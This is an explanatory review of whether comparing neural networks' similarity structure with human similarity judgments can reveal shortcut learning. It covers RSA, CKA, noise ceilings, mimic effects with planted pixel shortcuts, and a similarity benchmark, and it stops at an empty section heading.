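# Detecting shortcut learning by comparing models with human similarity judgments

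## Shortcuts, similarity structure and the idea of comparing them

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model solves its task using a cue that nobody intended. The model does well on the training data and standard tests but fails when conditions change. The usual example is a photograph classifier that identifies cows by the grass they stand on. Grass is a spurious cue because it is correlated with the label "cow" in the data but is not part of what people mean by "cow".

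Such a classifier may also group pictures in ways people would find odd. Most people sorting animal photographs would put a cow on a beach with the other cows, but a network that depends on grass may place it nearer to a camel in the desert. Comparing two systems by how each relates the same objects to one another is an old idea in psychology. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) cites work on it by Shepard and Chipman from 1970. When a model groups pictures differently from people, its developers should suspect that it is classifying by a shortcut.

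### Why test accuracy does not reveal a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but do not carry over to harder conditions, such as real use. In one of their examples, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others, the classifier could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone, and it had learned little about pneumonia itself.

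A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows why ordinary testing can miss shortcuts. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). Researchers usually split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set. The test set then has the same regularities as the training set, so all three rules work on both. The network had learned position, but the researchers could only see this when they moved the shapes around and its accuracy dropped to chance.

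So testing a model on systematically different images, called an out-of-distribution test, can reveal a shortcut, but somebody has to decide what to make different. An engineer who has never thought about metal tokens won't build a test set without them. Comparing the model with human similarity judgments is attractive because nobody has to name the cue in advance. Researchers only need to notice that the model and people disagree about which images are similar.

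### Measuring similarity in people

The similarity structure of a person or a model is the pattern of which items it treats as alike and which as different. The simplest way to measure it in people is to show them two pictures and ask them to rate how similar the pictures are, say from 1 to 7. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) describe two weaknesses of such ratings in *Human alignment of neural network representations*. Participants have to interpret the scale in the same way, and they have to be able to put a number on an impression.

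The odd-one-out task avoids both. A participant sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. The candelabra is the obvious choice when the other images show a cat and a dog, but people disagree when they show a knife and a table.

The best-known collection of such answers uses THINGS, a set of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. The first round collected 1.46 million answers from 5,301 online workers, and *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* raised the total to 4.70 million. This is still a small fraction of the more than one billion possible triplets. Researchers therefore measure the similarity of two objects by a choice probability, which is the chance that people keep the two together, averaged over the possible third objects. The averaging matters because the third object changes the answer. In *Core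 dimensions of human material perception*, participants treated chrome and moonstone as similar when the alternative was paper, but as dissimilar when it was tin.

Human similarity judgments also depend on the question people are asked. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026) gave the task to 695 students in separate groups. Some judged by appearance, some by function and concept, and some by where the objects would turn up. One of the demonstration triplets was a parrot, a chick and a tractor. The chick goes with the parrot by concept but with the tractor by context, since chicks and tractors both belong on a farm. There is therefore no single human similarity structure for a model to match. People asked which animal photographs came from the same sort of place would sort them by background, just as a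 grass-dependent classifier does.

### Measuring it in a network

A network turns each image into a list of numbers, the activations of the units in one of its layers. Two images are similar to the network when their lists are similar. A common measure of this similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

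This is enough to put a network through the odd-one-out task. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues compute the three cosines within a triplet, take the pair with the highest, and count the remaining image as the odd one out. The share of triplets on which this matches the human choice is the network's odd-one-out accuracy, and guessing gives one third. They also use a graded version. If the three pairs in a triplet have similarities s₁, s₂ and s₃, the probability that the first pair is the closest is

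p₁ = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃)

When one pair has similarity 1 and the other two have 0, the formula gives that pair a probability of 0.58 and each of the others 0.21.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares all the pairs at once. An analyst shows the same images to both systems and computes the distance between every two images within each system. For a network, the distance might be 1 minus the correlation between the two lists of activations; for people, it might be 1 minus the choice probability. Each system's distances form a square table called a dissimilarity matrix, with zeros down the diagonal. The matrix shows which distinctions a system preserves and which it discards (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013, *Representational geometry*). The analyst then correlates the entries of one matrix with the matching entries of the other. The method spread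 mainly because it doesn't require working out which unit in the network corresponds to what in a person's head.

The choice of correlation can change which model scores best. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations, because a model seldom predicts more than the order of the distances. For matrices with many tied values, they prefer Kendall's tau-a. In their simulation, two crude category models scored higher on the more familiar Spearman coefficient than the model that had generated the data.

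Computer scientists often use centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Let X and Y be the activation tables of two systems, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and shift every column so that it averages zero. In its simplest form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

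where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The top line adds up how strongly every unit in one system varies with every unit in the other, which turns out to equal a comparison of the two tables of image-to-image similarities. The bottom line scales the result to run from 0 to 1. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by a constant leaves the score alone. Published CKA scores are not always comparable, though, because software packages estimate the quantities in the formula differently.

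People disagree with one another, so no model can match them all. Each of these scores should therefore be compared with the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given that disagreement. Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for it. For the upper bound, they correlate each participant's matrix with the average of everyone's, which gives a slightly high value because the average includes that participant. For the lower bound, they leave the participant out of the average, which gives a slightly low value. For THINGS, the ceiling is about 67 percent, estimated from 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets, so a model that agrees with people on 60 percent of triplets would be close to the limit.

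Carelessness explains only some of the gap between 67 and 100 percent. In *THINGS-data*, the ceiling rose to 86 percent when the same participants saw the same triplet again after 16 to 20 others. That figure is probably too high, since some of them will have remembered their first answer, but it still leaves considerable room for lasting differences between people. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* gives an example. Nearly all its participants produced matrices that correlated with one another, but one participant's matrix looked more like the output of simple models of image features. This participant reported arranging the objects by shape rather than by kind, and would have looked like a model with a shortcut when compared with the others.

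### Four photographs

Four photographs can illustrate the comparison: a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand. People group them by animal, while the model groups them by background. For each grouping, each of the six possible pairs gets a distance of 0 if both photographs are in the same group and 1 if they are in different groups.

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
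| Cow on grass, cow on sand | 0 | 1 |
| Cow on grass, camel on grass | 1 | 0 |
| Cow on grass, camel on sand | 1 | 1 |
| Cow on sand, camel on grass | 1 | 1 |
| Cow on sand, camel on sand | 1 | 0 |
| Camel on grass, camel on sand | 0 | 1 |

Each column averages 2/3, and two of the six rows have a 1 in both columns. The covariance is therefore 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9. Each column has a variance of 2/9, so the correlation is −1/9 divided by 2/9, or −0.5. A model that sorted by animal would have had a correlation of 1. The odd-one-out task shows the mismatch just as clearly. There are four ways to choose three of the four pictures, and the model picks a different odd one out from people every time.

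The correlation is negative because the set is so small, and a negative value shouldn't be expected in general. With ten photographs of each combination instead of one, the same two sorting rules correlate at −0.03. Linear CKA is exactly 0 when one system has a single unit for the animal and the other has a single unit for the background. The evidence of a shortcut is how far the model's score falls below the ceiling. Four pictures are also too few for a real study, because they can be shuffled in only 24 ways. The toolbox from Nili and colleagues requires at least 20 stimuli for its shuffling test of whether two matrices are related.

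The example works because animal and background vary independently. If every cow had stood on grass and every camel on sand, the two matrices would have been identical. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with apples. If red apples in an experiment tend to be ripe and green ones don't, brain activity that follows colour will look like a representation of ripeness. The remedy is to include a variety of apple that may stay green when ripe. Cue-conflict images do the same for shape and texture by giving an object of one class the surface texture of another.

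The similarity comparison can reveal a shortcut only if the set includes pictures in which either the spurious cue or the intended one appears without the other, whether or not anybody planned it. This partly weakens the promise that nobody needs to name the cue in advance. The cow on sand is already an out-of-distribution picture, and anyone who has it can check whether the model calls it a cow. The similarity comparison is still useful because it needs no correct labels and can use pictures of things that the model was never trained to classify.

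### From divergence to shortcut

The inference being tested is that a model probably relies on a shortcut if its similarity structure differs from people's. This depends on two assumptions, either of which can be wrong. The first is that the distances inside a network show which cue its decisions depend on, and the second is that human similarity judgments follow the cue the task intends.

Distances between a network's representations depend on how much of its activity goes to a feature, not on whether the network uses that feature. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues imagine two systems that both carry signals A and B. One devotes 99 percent of its units to A and 1 percent to B, and the other does the reverse. RSA rates them as very dissimilar although they hold the same information. For the four photographs, suppose one system has 99 units for the animal and one for the background,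 and the other has one for the animal and 99 for the background. With squared distances, their matrices correlate at −0.48, almost the same as the score that revealed the shortcut. Yet the second system could classify using only its single animal unit, and it would then never mistake a cow on sand for a camel.

Trained networks show the effect too. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that two networks that both computed a pair of difficult features appeared less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only easy ones. Pohl and colleagues distinguish between whether activity carries information about a feature and whether anything downstream uses that information. RSA addresses the first question, but whether a network relies on a shortcut depends on the second.

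Suppose, though, that the distances do reflect the cue in use. Divergence from people still lumps together cues of quite different standing.

The comparison should work best for cues that people can see but don't use, such as the grass under a cow or the hospital's metal token, because people and the model will group the images differently. But a cue that people ignore may still be a good one. Geirhos and colleagues note that we don't always want a model to match the human decision rule, and that in medicine we may want it to do better than people. A network that used a real sign of disease that radiologists overlook would diverge from radiologists as much as one that relied on the token.

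Networks can also classify images by fine, high-frequency patterns that are almost invisible to people, so human similarity judgments do not reflect them. Whether the comparison detects these patterns depends on how much of the network's activity they account for. Even if it detects one, the judgments cannot show whether the pattern is a camera artefact or a real property of the object, because people cannot tell by looking at the pictures.

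The most awkward cues for this comparison are those that people use but would reject on reflection. Geirhos and colleagues describe an Amazon hiring tool, trained on past human decisions, that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could still infer gender from details such as the name of an all-women college. The college name served as a demographic proxy, a feature that lets a model infer sex, age, ethnicity or a similar trait and use it in place of the intended evidence. Recruiters with the same bias might well group the résumés as the model does. The comparison would then show close agreement between the model and people, but only because they shared the bias.

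### Misses and false alarms

How useful the inference is in practice depends on how often the comparison misses a shortcut and how often it raises a false alarm by flagging a difference that no shortcut caused. The hiring tool would probably be a miss. The network with the overlooked sign of disease would be a false alarm, and so would the system with 99 background units that classifies by the remaining one.

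Counting misses or false alarms requires knowing independently whether the model has a shortcut. Researchers can establish this by planting a shortcut in the training data, or by changing the suspected cue and checking whether the model's answers change. A low similarity score alone is not enough, because its reliability is what is being tested. Researchers also have to choose the score below which a model is flagged. A stricter cut-off catches more shortcuts but also flags more models without shortcuts, so a low miss rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

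The reliability of a flag also depends on how common shortcuts are. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a shortcut, and the comparison misses a fifth of these and wrongly flags a fifth of the other 90. It would flag 26 models, 18 of them without a shortcut.

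## Theory and simulation: different cues, same similarity structure

A classifier that relies on grass can produce the same dissimilarity matrix as a person who looks at the animal. Whether it does depends largely on which photographs the analyst picks, and a little algebra shows why.

### The score for two systems that use different cues

Suppose that the squared distance between items i and j in a system is a weighted sum over cues:

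D(i,j) = w₁d₁(i,j) + w₂d₂(i,j) + …

Here d₁(i,j) is the squared difference between the two items on cue 1, and w₁ is the weight of that cue in the system. Euclidean distances add up like this when each cue has its own units, or at least its own direction in the space of activations. Call the person's weights a₁ and a₂ and the model's weights b₁ and b₂, and let C₁₂ be the covariance of d₁ and d₂ across all pairs of items. With two cues, the RSA score (taken as an ordinary correlation) is

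[a₁b₁C₁₁ + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)C₁₂ + a₂b₂C₂₂] / √(VₐV_b)

where Vₐ = a₁²C₁₁ + 2a₁a₂C₁₂ + a₂²C₂₂, and V_b is the same expression with the model's weights.

If the person uses only cue 1 and the model only cue 2, then a₂ and b₁ are zero and most of the terms vanish. What remains is

a₁b₂C₁₂ / √(a₁²C₁₁ · b₂²C₂₂) = C₁₂ / √(C₁₁C₂₂)

The weights cancel, so the result doesn't depend on either system, only on the correlation between the two cues' distances across the chosen items. The same is true of rank correlations, because multiplying a set of distances by a positive weight doesn't change their order.

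If the photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand, the distances based on animal and on background are identical, so the score is 1 whatever mixture of the two cues the model uses. Pairing each animal with each background, as in the four photographs described earlier, removes this overlap. The table shows the model's score when compared with people who judge only by the animal, first for those four photographs and then for a set with ten of each combination.

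| Background's share of the model's squared distance | Score, 4 photographs | Score, 40 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 80% | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| 100% | −0.50 | −0.03 |

The model with a 20 percent share is the worrying one. Its final layer could use only the background, in which case the model would classify every cow on sand as a camel. It would still score 0.97 against human judgments, and human data are noisy enough that few analysts would flag a shortfall of 0.03.

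Partial crossing helps less than one might expect. In a set of 100 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, with nine in ten cows on grass and nine in ten camels on sand, the animal and background distances correlate at 0.64. A model that used only the background would therefore score 0.64, and one that weighted the two cues equally would score 0.90.

Cues whose distances correlate in this way are second-order confounds. An ordinary confound only has to predict the label, as grass predicts "cow", but a second-order confound also has to put the classes at the right distances from one another. Two classes have only one distance between them, so almost any cue that predicts the label meets this requirement. Ten classes have 45 distances, so a cue could predict all ten labels perfectly and still arrange the classes quite differently from how people do. Second-order confounds might therefore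 be rare in realistic data.

### The mimic and modulation effects

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, tested that hope in four studies. The simplest has no neural network in it. It uses points in a two-dimensional feature space, which stand for pictures of birds, bicycles, dogs and airplanes, and two systems whose workings are known exactly. Each system has a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs inside the system without computing their representations. For inputs x and y the kernels are

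exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) and x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The left kernel depends on the distance between the points, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The right kernel is the cosine, which depends only on the angle between the points as seen from the origin. The distance kernel corresponds to a representation with infinitely many dimensions, while the cosine kernel projects every point onto a circle.

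The birds and bicycles form two clusters of 50 points, centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1). The clusters are far apart and lie in different directions from the origin, so both distance and cosine separate them, and the two systems produce highly correlated similarity matrices. The dogs and airplanes cluster around (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are the same distance apart as the first two, about 9.9 units, but they lie on one line through the origin, so their cosine is 1. The distance kernel still separates the clusters but the cosine kernel does not, so the correlation between the matrices is low.

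This example shows two effects that Dujmović and colleagues name. In the mimic effect, systems that transform their inputs in very different ways have similar dissimilarity matrices. In the modulation effect, the score for the same two systems depends on the choice of test items. Both effects follow from the formula above, with distance and angle as the two cues.

### One pixel per class

One could object that they picked the kernels and the points to produce this result. Their next study used real images and VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 16 layers of weights. They started with a version trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures such as ships, dogs and airplanes. They then measured the distances between the ten classes in the last convolutional layer, just before the part of the network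 that assigns labels.

Next they built a shortcut into new copies of CIFAR-10 by adding a single coloured pixel to every image, always in the same place for a given class. A network could get every label right from the pixel alone. A search program chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the class distances in the normal network. If the normal network put cats near dogs, the cat pixel was near the dog pixel. A second version used layouts unrelated to the normal network's distances, and a third used layouts that ran opposite to them. The team repeated all of this with ten layouts of each kind.

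The networks trained on these copies relied entirely on the pixel. They classified images perfectly when it was present and performed near chance when it was missing. The normal network did equally well with or without the pixel.

The RSA scores depended on whether the images contained the pixel. On images without it, all three kinds of shortcut network scored low against the normal network. On images with it, the networks with the matching layout scored close to the ceiling, about as high as two normally trained networks score against each other, while those with the unrelated or opposite layout scored much lower.

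The score was high only when the pixels had the right geometry. Dujmović and colleagues use this result to argue against the possibility that the shortcut networks had kept the normal network's representation and only the final classifying layers had switched to the pixel. In that case, they argue, the score should have been high for every layout, since all these networks had the same starting weights and training.

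For detecting shortcuts, the combination of accuracy and similarity matters more than the high score alone. On images without the pixel, the comparison would flag every shortcut network, but anyone with labels could already see the problem from the drop in accuracy. On images with the pixel and an unrelated layout, accuracy is perfect but similarity is low, so the comparison catches a shortcut that the ordinary test misses. On images with the pixel and a matching layout, accuracy and similarity both look fine, so the shortcut goes undetected.

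This suggests using test images from a different source than the training data. A metal token in one hospital's X-rays won't appear in a standard set of object photographs, so it can't help a network match human similarity judgments of those photographs. This helps less with a cue such as grass, which appears behind cows in almost any collection.

### Matching activity in the brain

The other two studies replaced the normal network with the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region late in visual processing that responds to objects. Neither used human similarity judgments, but the algebra is the same for any target matrix.

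In the monkey experiment, the target came from existing recordings of two macaques that had seen 3,200 images in eight categories, including faces, fruits, chairs and boats. The team used a white 5-by-5-pixel patch as the shortcut because the image set was too small for networks to learn from a single pixel. They again made layouts that matched the target distances, were unrelated to them or ran opposite to them. This time the shortcut networks started from random weights, so any resemblance to the monkeys couldn't come from earlier training on photographs.

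With the patch present, the networks with a matching layout scored as high on similarity to the monkeys as an ordinary network trained on ImageNet and the unmodified images. The other layouts scored significantly lower, and all the shortcut networks scored low when the patch was missing. A matrix of eight categories contains only 28 distances, so it is easier to match than a larger one, but Dujmović and colleagues report qualitatively similar results with all 3,200 images.

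These layouts were still tailored to the target, whereas no search program arranges a natural cue such as texture to match a brain. The last study therefore placed the pixels without using any brain data. Its images showed human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects and artificial objects, and the team positioned the pixels by hand to follow the hierarchy of these categories. In one arrangement, the pixels were near the top of the image for inanimate classes and near the bottom for animate ones, with humans on the left and animals on the right. The team compared five such arrangements with random placements, using a published matrix of human brain responses to 92 images.

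The networks with hierarchical pixels matched the human data as well as an ordinary network did, and those with random pixels did significantly worse. This is the most relevant of the four studies, because natural cues may well follow the same hierarchy. In shape, colour and texture, dogs and cats resemble each other more than either resembles an airplane. So a network that used only texture could have much the same coarse similarity structure as a person who used only shape.

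Dujmović and colleagues conclude that misleadingly high scores are probable, not just possible. Their experiments support this less firmly than they support the mimic effect itself, because someone chose the arrangement of pixels. The researchers grant that their results don't show whether such confounds explain any published score. In the two brain studies, the shortcut networks also only had to match an ordinary network's score, which may be well below the noise ceiling. The studies don't provide a miss rate, because the experimenters decided how often the layout would match.

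Standard statistical remedies don't solve the problem. Analysts must identify a confound before they can regress it out or balance the data for it, and cross-validation doesn't help when the confound is present in every part of the data. Changing the distance measure doesn't remove the correlated cues from the images.

### Same answers, different similarity structure

Conversely, networks can give identical answers but have very different similarity structures. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly when this is possible for a simple kind of network.

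The network has two linear layers. A weight matrix W₁ turns the input x into hidden activity h = W₁x, and a second matrix W₂ turns that into the output, W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel, but the hidden activity becomes Qh. This changes the pattern of distances between items unless Q only rotates, reflects or uniformly scales the space.

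The earlier system with 99 background units triggered a false alarm for this reason. If the output depends only on the animal, strengthening the background in the hidden layer can lower the score on the 40 photographs from 0.97 to 0.22 without changing any answers.

Braun and colleagues divide the possible inputs into directions that matter for the task, directions that vary in the training data but don't matter, and directions that never occur in the data. They then derive formulas for four types of solution, all with the lowest possible training error.

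| Type of solution | What it also keeps as small as possible | Similarity matrix of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Largely free |
| Least-squares | The combined map from input to output | Largely free |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activity and output weights | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | Both sets of weights | Fixed by the training data |

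In general linear and least-squares solutions, the hidden layer can carry irrelevant information as long as the output weights cancel it. One demonstration used a task in which a network learned where items belong in a hierarchy. Some weights solved the task perfectly even though the hidden representations of the items, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant, so the similarity matrix had plenty of structure that didn't match the task's.

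Minimum-norm solutions can't do this, because carrying irrelevant information would make the activity or the weights larger than necessary. Solutions of the same type can still differ by a rotation, but a rotation preserves all distances. In the hierarchy task, items that were close in the hierarchy were also close in the hidden layer of the minimum representation-norm solution. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the distances reflected both the hierarchy and the input statistics.

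Networks then drifted at random among solutions of each type while RSA scores were computed. When a network was free to change its similarity matrix, its scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks being compared computed the same function. Scores stayed steady when both networks had fixed matrices. Even so, minimum representation-norm and minimum weight-norm networks did not match perfectly when they computed the same function.

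Braun and colleagues prove that robustness to noise in the weights guarantees that a network belongs to one of the types with fixed matrices, but low error on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. When the output weights are slightly wrong, unnecessary hidden activity adds to the error, so the most robust solutions are those with minimum representation-norm. The proof covers linear networks, but they found similar behaviour in a small nonlinear network that reads handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activity for 1,024 training images to look like a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any image in the training set.

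A network could have these solutions, but ordinary training may not find them. When the digit network was trained from small initial weights, its similarity matrix did reflect the task, and gradient descent, the usual training method, often favours solutions with small weights. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce a similarity matrix that looks like an elephant.

Trained networks nevertheless systematically distort the importance of cues. In one experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, a network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two features of them. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network learned both perfectly. According to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, the easy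 feature explained over 50 percent of the variance in the network's last hidden layer and the hard feature only around 5 percent.

With a ratio of ten to one, the formula gives the network a score of 0.995 against a system that used only the easy feature and 0.10 against one that used only the hard feature, if the rest of the activity is ignored and the two features' distances are assumed to be uncorrelated. The measured pattern was similar. Networks that computed both features closely resembled those that computed only the easy one and were very different from those that computed only the hard one.

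Shortcuts are often easy cues, so a network that had learned both a shortcut and the intended cue could look as though it had learned only the shortcut. This would be a false alarm if its answers depended on the intended cue. The comparison could also miss a more complicated shortcut if that shortcut accounted for only a few percent of the network's activity and the rest reflected an easy distinction that people also make, such as animate versus inanimate.

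This bias also affects the noise ceiling. The hard-feature networks matched one another less well than they matched an easy-feature network, so the easy-feature network would have looked excellent against a ceiling based on the hard-feature networks' agreement, even though it couldn't do their task. Lampinen and colleagues warn that the same may happen with people or animals. Part of what looks like noise between individuals may be important information that each of them represents differently.

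Switching to another similarity measure is unlikely to help much. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports similar results with CKA, Euclidean distances and rank correlations. Nearly all common measures depend on variance in some way, and one that didn't would weight noise as heavily as real cues.

### Whether hard tasks force networks to agree

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) are more optimistic. In *Contravariance Theory*, they argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so networks that succeed at a hard task without wasted capacity should end up alike. They prove versions of this for networks with common nonlinearities.

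One theorem is that if two networks' activities in neighbouring layers match up to a linear transformation plus a constant, then under suitable conditions at least a fraction m/d of the individual units must match too. Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of nonlinear units that any network of that design needs there to do the task. Another theorem is that if two minimal networks match at their last layer, they almost always match at the earlier layers too.

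The theorem probably wouldn't rule out the pixel networks, because adding a diagnostic pixel makes the task easy. A network needs few nonlinear units to find a pixel, so m is small and the guarantee is weak. Networks tend to learn shortcuts because they are easy, so the theorem offers the least protection where a shortcut exists. It is also unclear how close real networks come to being minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a network with many weights may still use most of the units in each layer, but they leave measuring this to future work.

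Their guarantee doesn't extend to raw RSA or CKA scores. Copying a unit several times and dividing its output weight among the copies doesn't change the function a network computes, but it multiplies that unit's contribution to the distances. Four copies of a background unit have the same effect as doubling its activity. Yamins and Nayebi show that such copying can make two networks with the same function look arbitrarily different.

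They propose correcting for this by splitting each similarity matrix into a core that reflects the task and a remainder produced by copies, scaling and other irrelevant differences. Comparing only the cores should remove many false alarms. It would not reduce the mimic effect, because the core of a pixel network is the layout of its pixels.

Predicting one system's activity from the other's by linear regression avoids the problem with copies, because regression can adjust the weights. But in simulations by Braun and colleagues, how well one network predicted another depended mainly on each network's type of solution, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

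### Separating the cues

If the trouble comes from correlated distances, an experimenter can choose images in which the distances aren't correlated. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* that researchers must do this if they use RSA to study how closely networks resemble people.

One approach replaces the human matrix, which mixes many cues, with matrices that each express a single hypothesis. Bracci, Mraz and colleagues (2023) did this for animals and their surroundings in *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems*. They used pictures of six animals on neutral backgrounds and separate pictures of the places where those animals live, such as a polar bear and an ice landscape. One matrix grouped all the animals together and all the scenes together. Another put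 each animal close to its own scene. The two matrices were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so a system that matched one would not appear to match the other. The team also paired animals of similar shape with different scenes so that body shape would not predict habitat.

They tested four networks trained to recognise objects. The middle and later layers separated animals from scenes, but in the final layers each animal was close to its scene. The polar bear's representation had moved towards that of the ice, even though its photograph contained no ice, as one would expect if the networks had learned to use backgrounds during training. The effect depended on how often the animals and scenes occurred together in the training images.

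The same result could have looked reassuring if the networks had been compared with human judgments without specifying what people were judging. When people judged which pictures would occur together, their answers correlated with the networks' final layers at 0.46 to 0.65 (on a transformed scale where values can exceed 1). In brain scans of 19 volunteers, the visual areas mostly distinguished animals from scenes, while areas in the frontal and parietal cortex showed a small effect of animals and scenes occurring together. Whether the networks looked human therefore depended on which human responses they were compared with. The hypothesis matrices made it possible to identify the cue, but only after someone had thought of backgrounds as a possibility.

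An algorithm can also choose the images. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, generated images for which several models predict different distances. They used six VGG-16 networks, trained on different tasks or data, and a program that draws three-dimensional faces. The algorithm adjusted the faces until each network's distances matched those of a second copy of the same network better than those of any other network. In effect, it searched for faces on which the networks' cues were not second-order confounds.

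Ninety people then arranged pairs of faces by how different they looked, with 30 people assigned to each of three sets of faces. With randomly drawn faces, no network predicted the judgments significantly better than all the others. The same was true of a set designed to range evenly from identical to very different pairs, on which all six networks came close to the noise ceiling. With the controversial faces, the network trained to recover the drawing program's settings from the finished picture beat the other five. The result held with a second controversial set. However, this network had an advantage because its training used the same program that drew the test faces.

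*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) also found that controversial faces help distinguish between models. Every layer of every network made predictions clearly distinct from those of all the other networks. Only layers within the same network remained hard to tell apart.

Human similarity judgments for the evenly spaced set were highly reliable, but six networks with different training all came close to the best possible score, so the comparison could barely distinguish them. One of these networks could have relied on a shortcut, so a high score on a human similarity test does not necessarily rule out shortcut learning.

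Controversial images could also help detect shortcuts. An algorithm could search for pictures on which the distances of a suspect network and a reference network disagree, and people could judge those pictures, so nobody would have to name the cue. The reference network would have to lack the shortcut, however. If both networks had learned to use grass, their distances would agree when the grass was missing, so the search would not favor a picture of a cow on sand.

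### Similarity structure as the representation itself

One philosophical reply is that the mimic effect may not be a mistake. Holists about mental content think a representation gets its meaning from its relations to the other representations in the same system. On this view, if a pixel network relates ten classes to one another just as a normal network does, the two networks represent those classes in the same way. Externalists disagree because they think a representation's content depends on what it responds to in the world.

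Dujmović and colleagues point out that the modulation effect is awkward for holists. The same two networks match only when the pixel is present, so a holist who claims that they represent things alike has to specify for which set of images. The dispute matters little for detecting shortcuts, because the pixel network still fails when the pixel disappears, even if holists are right about the word "representation".

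If representational similarity meant something much stricter than a high RSA score, it would be safe to infer functional similarity from it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines it as agreement on the task of reconstructing the entire input. Two systems that are similar in this sense are also similar on every task whose answer is determined by the input. A pixel network and a normal network would not qualify, because each discards information that the other keeps.

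Even RSA offers a guarantee when the match is perfect. If two systems have identical Euclidean distances between all the items in a set, their representations of those items differ only by a shift, rotation or reflection, so any linear readout that works for one will work for the other after the same adjustment. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* makes the related point that a full distance matrix, measured so that noise is equal in all directions, captures the information available to any linear readout. The guarantee covers only the items in the matrix. On CIFAR-10 images with the pixel, the normal network and the matching pixel network had similar matrices and both classified well. Without the pixel, their matrices no longer matched and only the normal network could still classify the images.

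## Planted shortcuts: can similarity measures tell networks apart?

The single-pixel networks went undetected because a search program had chosen pixel positions that matched a normal network's class distances. Accidental shortcuts aren't tuned this way. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) planted shortcuts without such tuning and tested whether 24 similarity measures could distinguish the networks that had learned them from those that hadn't.

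### How the benchmark leaks labels

For images, the shortcut was a small coloured dot at a random position, with a different colour for each class. In one version of the training set, every dot had the colour of its class, so a network could read the label from the dot alone. In three others, 75, 50 or 25 percent of the dots revealed the label, and in the last the colours were random. For text, the team put a symbol for the label in front of each sentence or, for one language model, put the answer itself in the prompt. For graph networks, which classify items such as papers that cite one another partly by their links, the team added a code for the label to each item's description.

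They trained five networks on each version, using different random seeds, and checked accuracy on test items with random shortcuts. Networks that relied more on the dot lost more accuracy. They dropped some of the groups that overlapped in accuracy. For images, this left three groups of five networks, trained with random dots, 75 percent leakage and 100 percent leakage respectively.

The check was necessary because networks don't always learn a planted shortcut. Leaking the labels affected accuracy less on Cora, a small citation graph, than on other datasets, probably because the networks could easily fit the training labels without the leak.

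The similarity scores also came from test items with random shortcuts, which, like the cow on sand, separate the shortcut from the object. A network that uses the dot represents a teapot and a terrier as similar when both have a blue dot, while one that uses the object represents them as different. All the activations came from the last hidden layer. A network computes its answer directly from that layer, so the loss of accuracy confirms that the shortcut is present there.

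### What the score means

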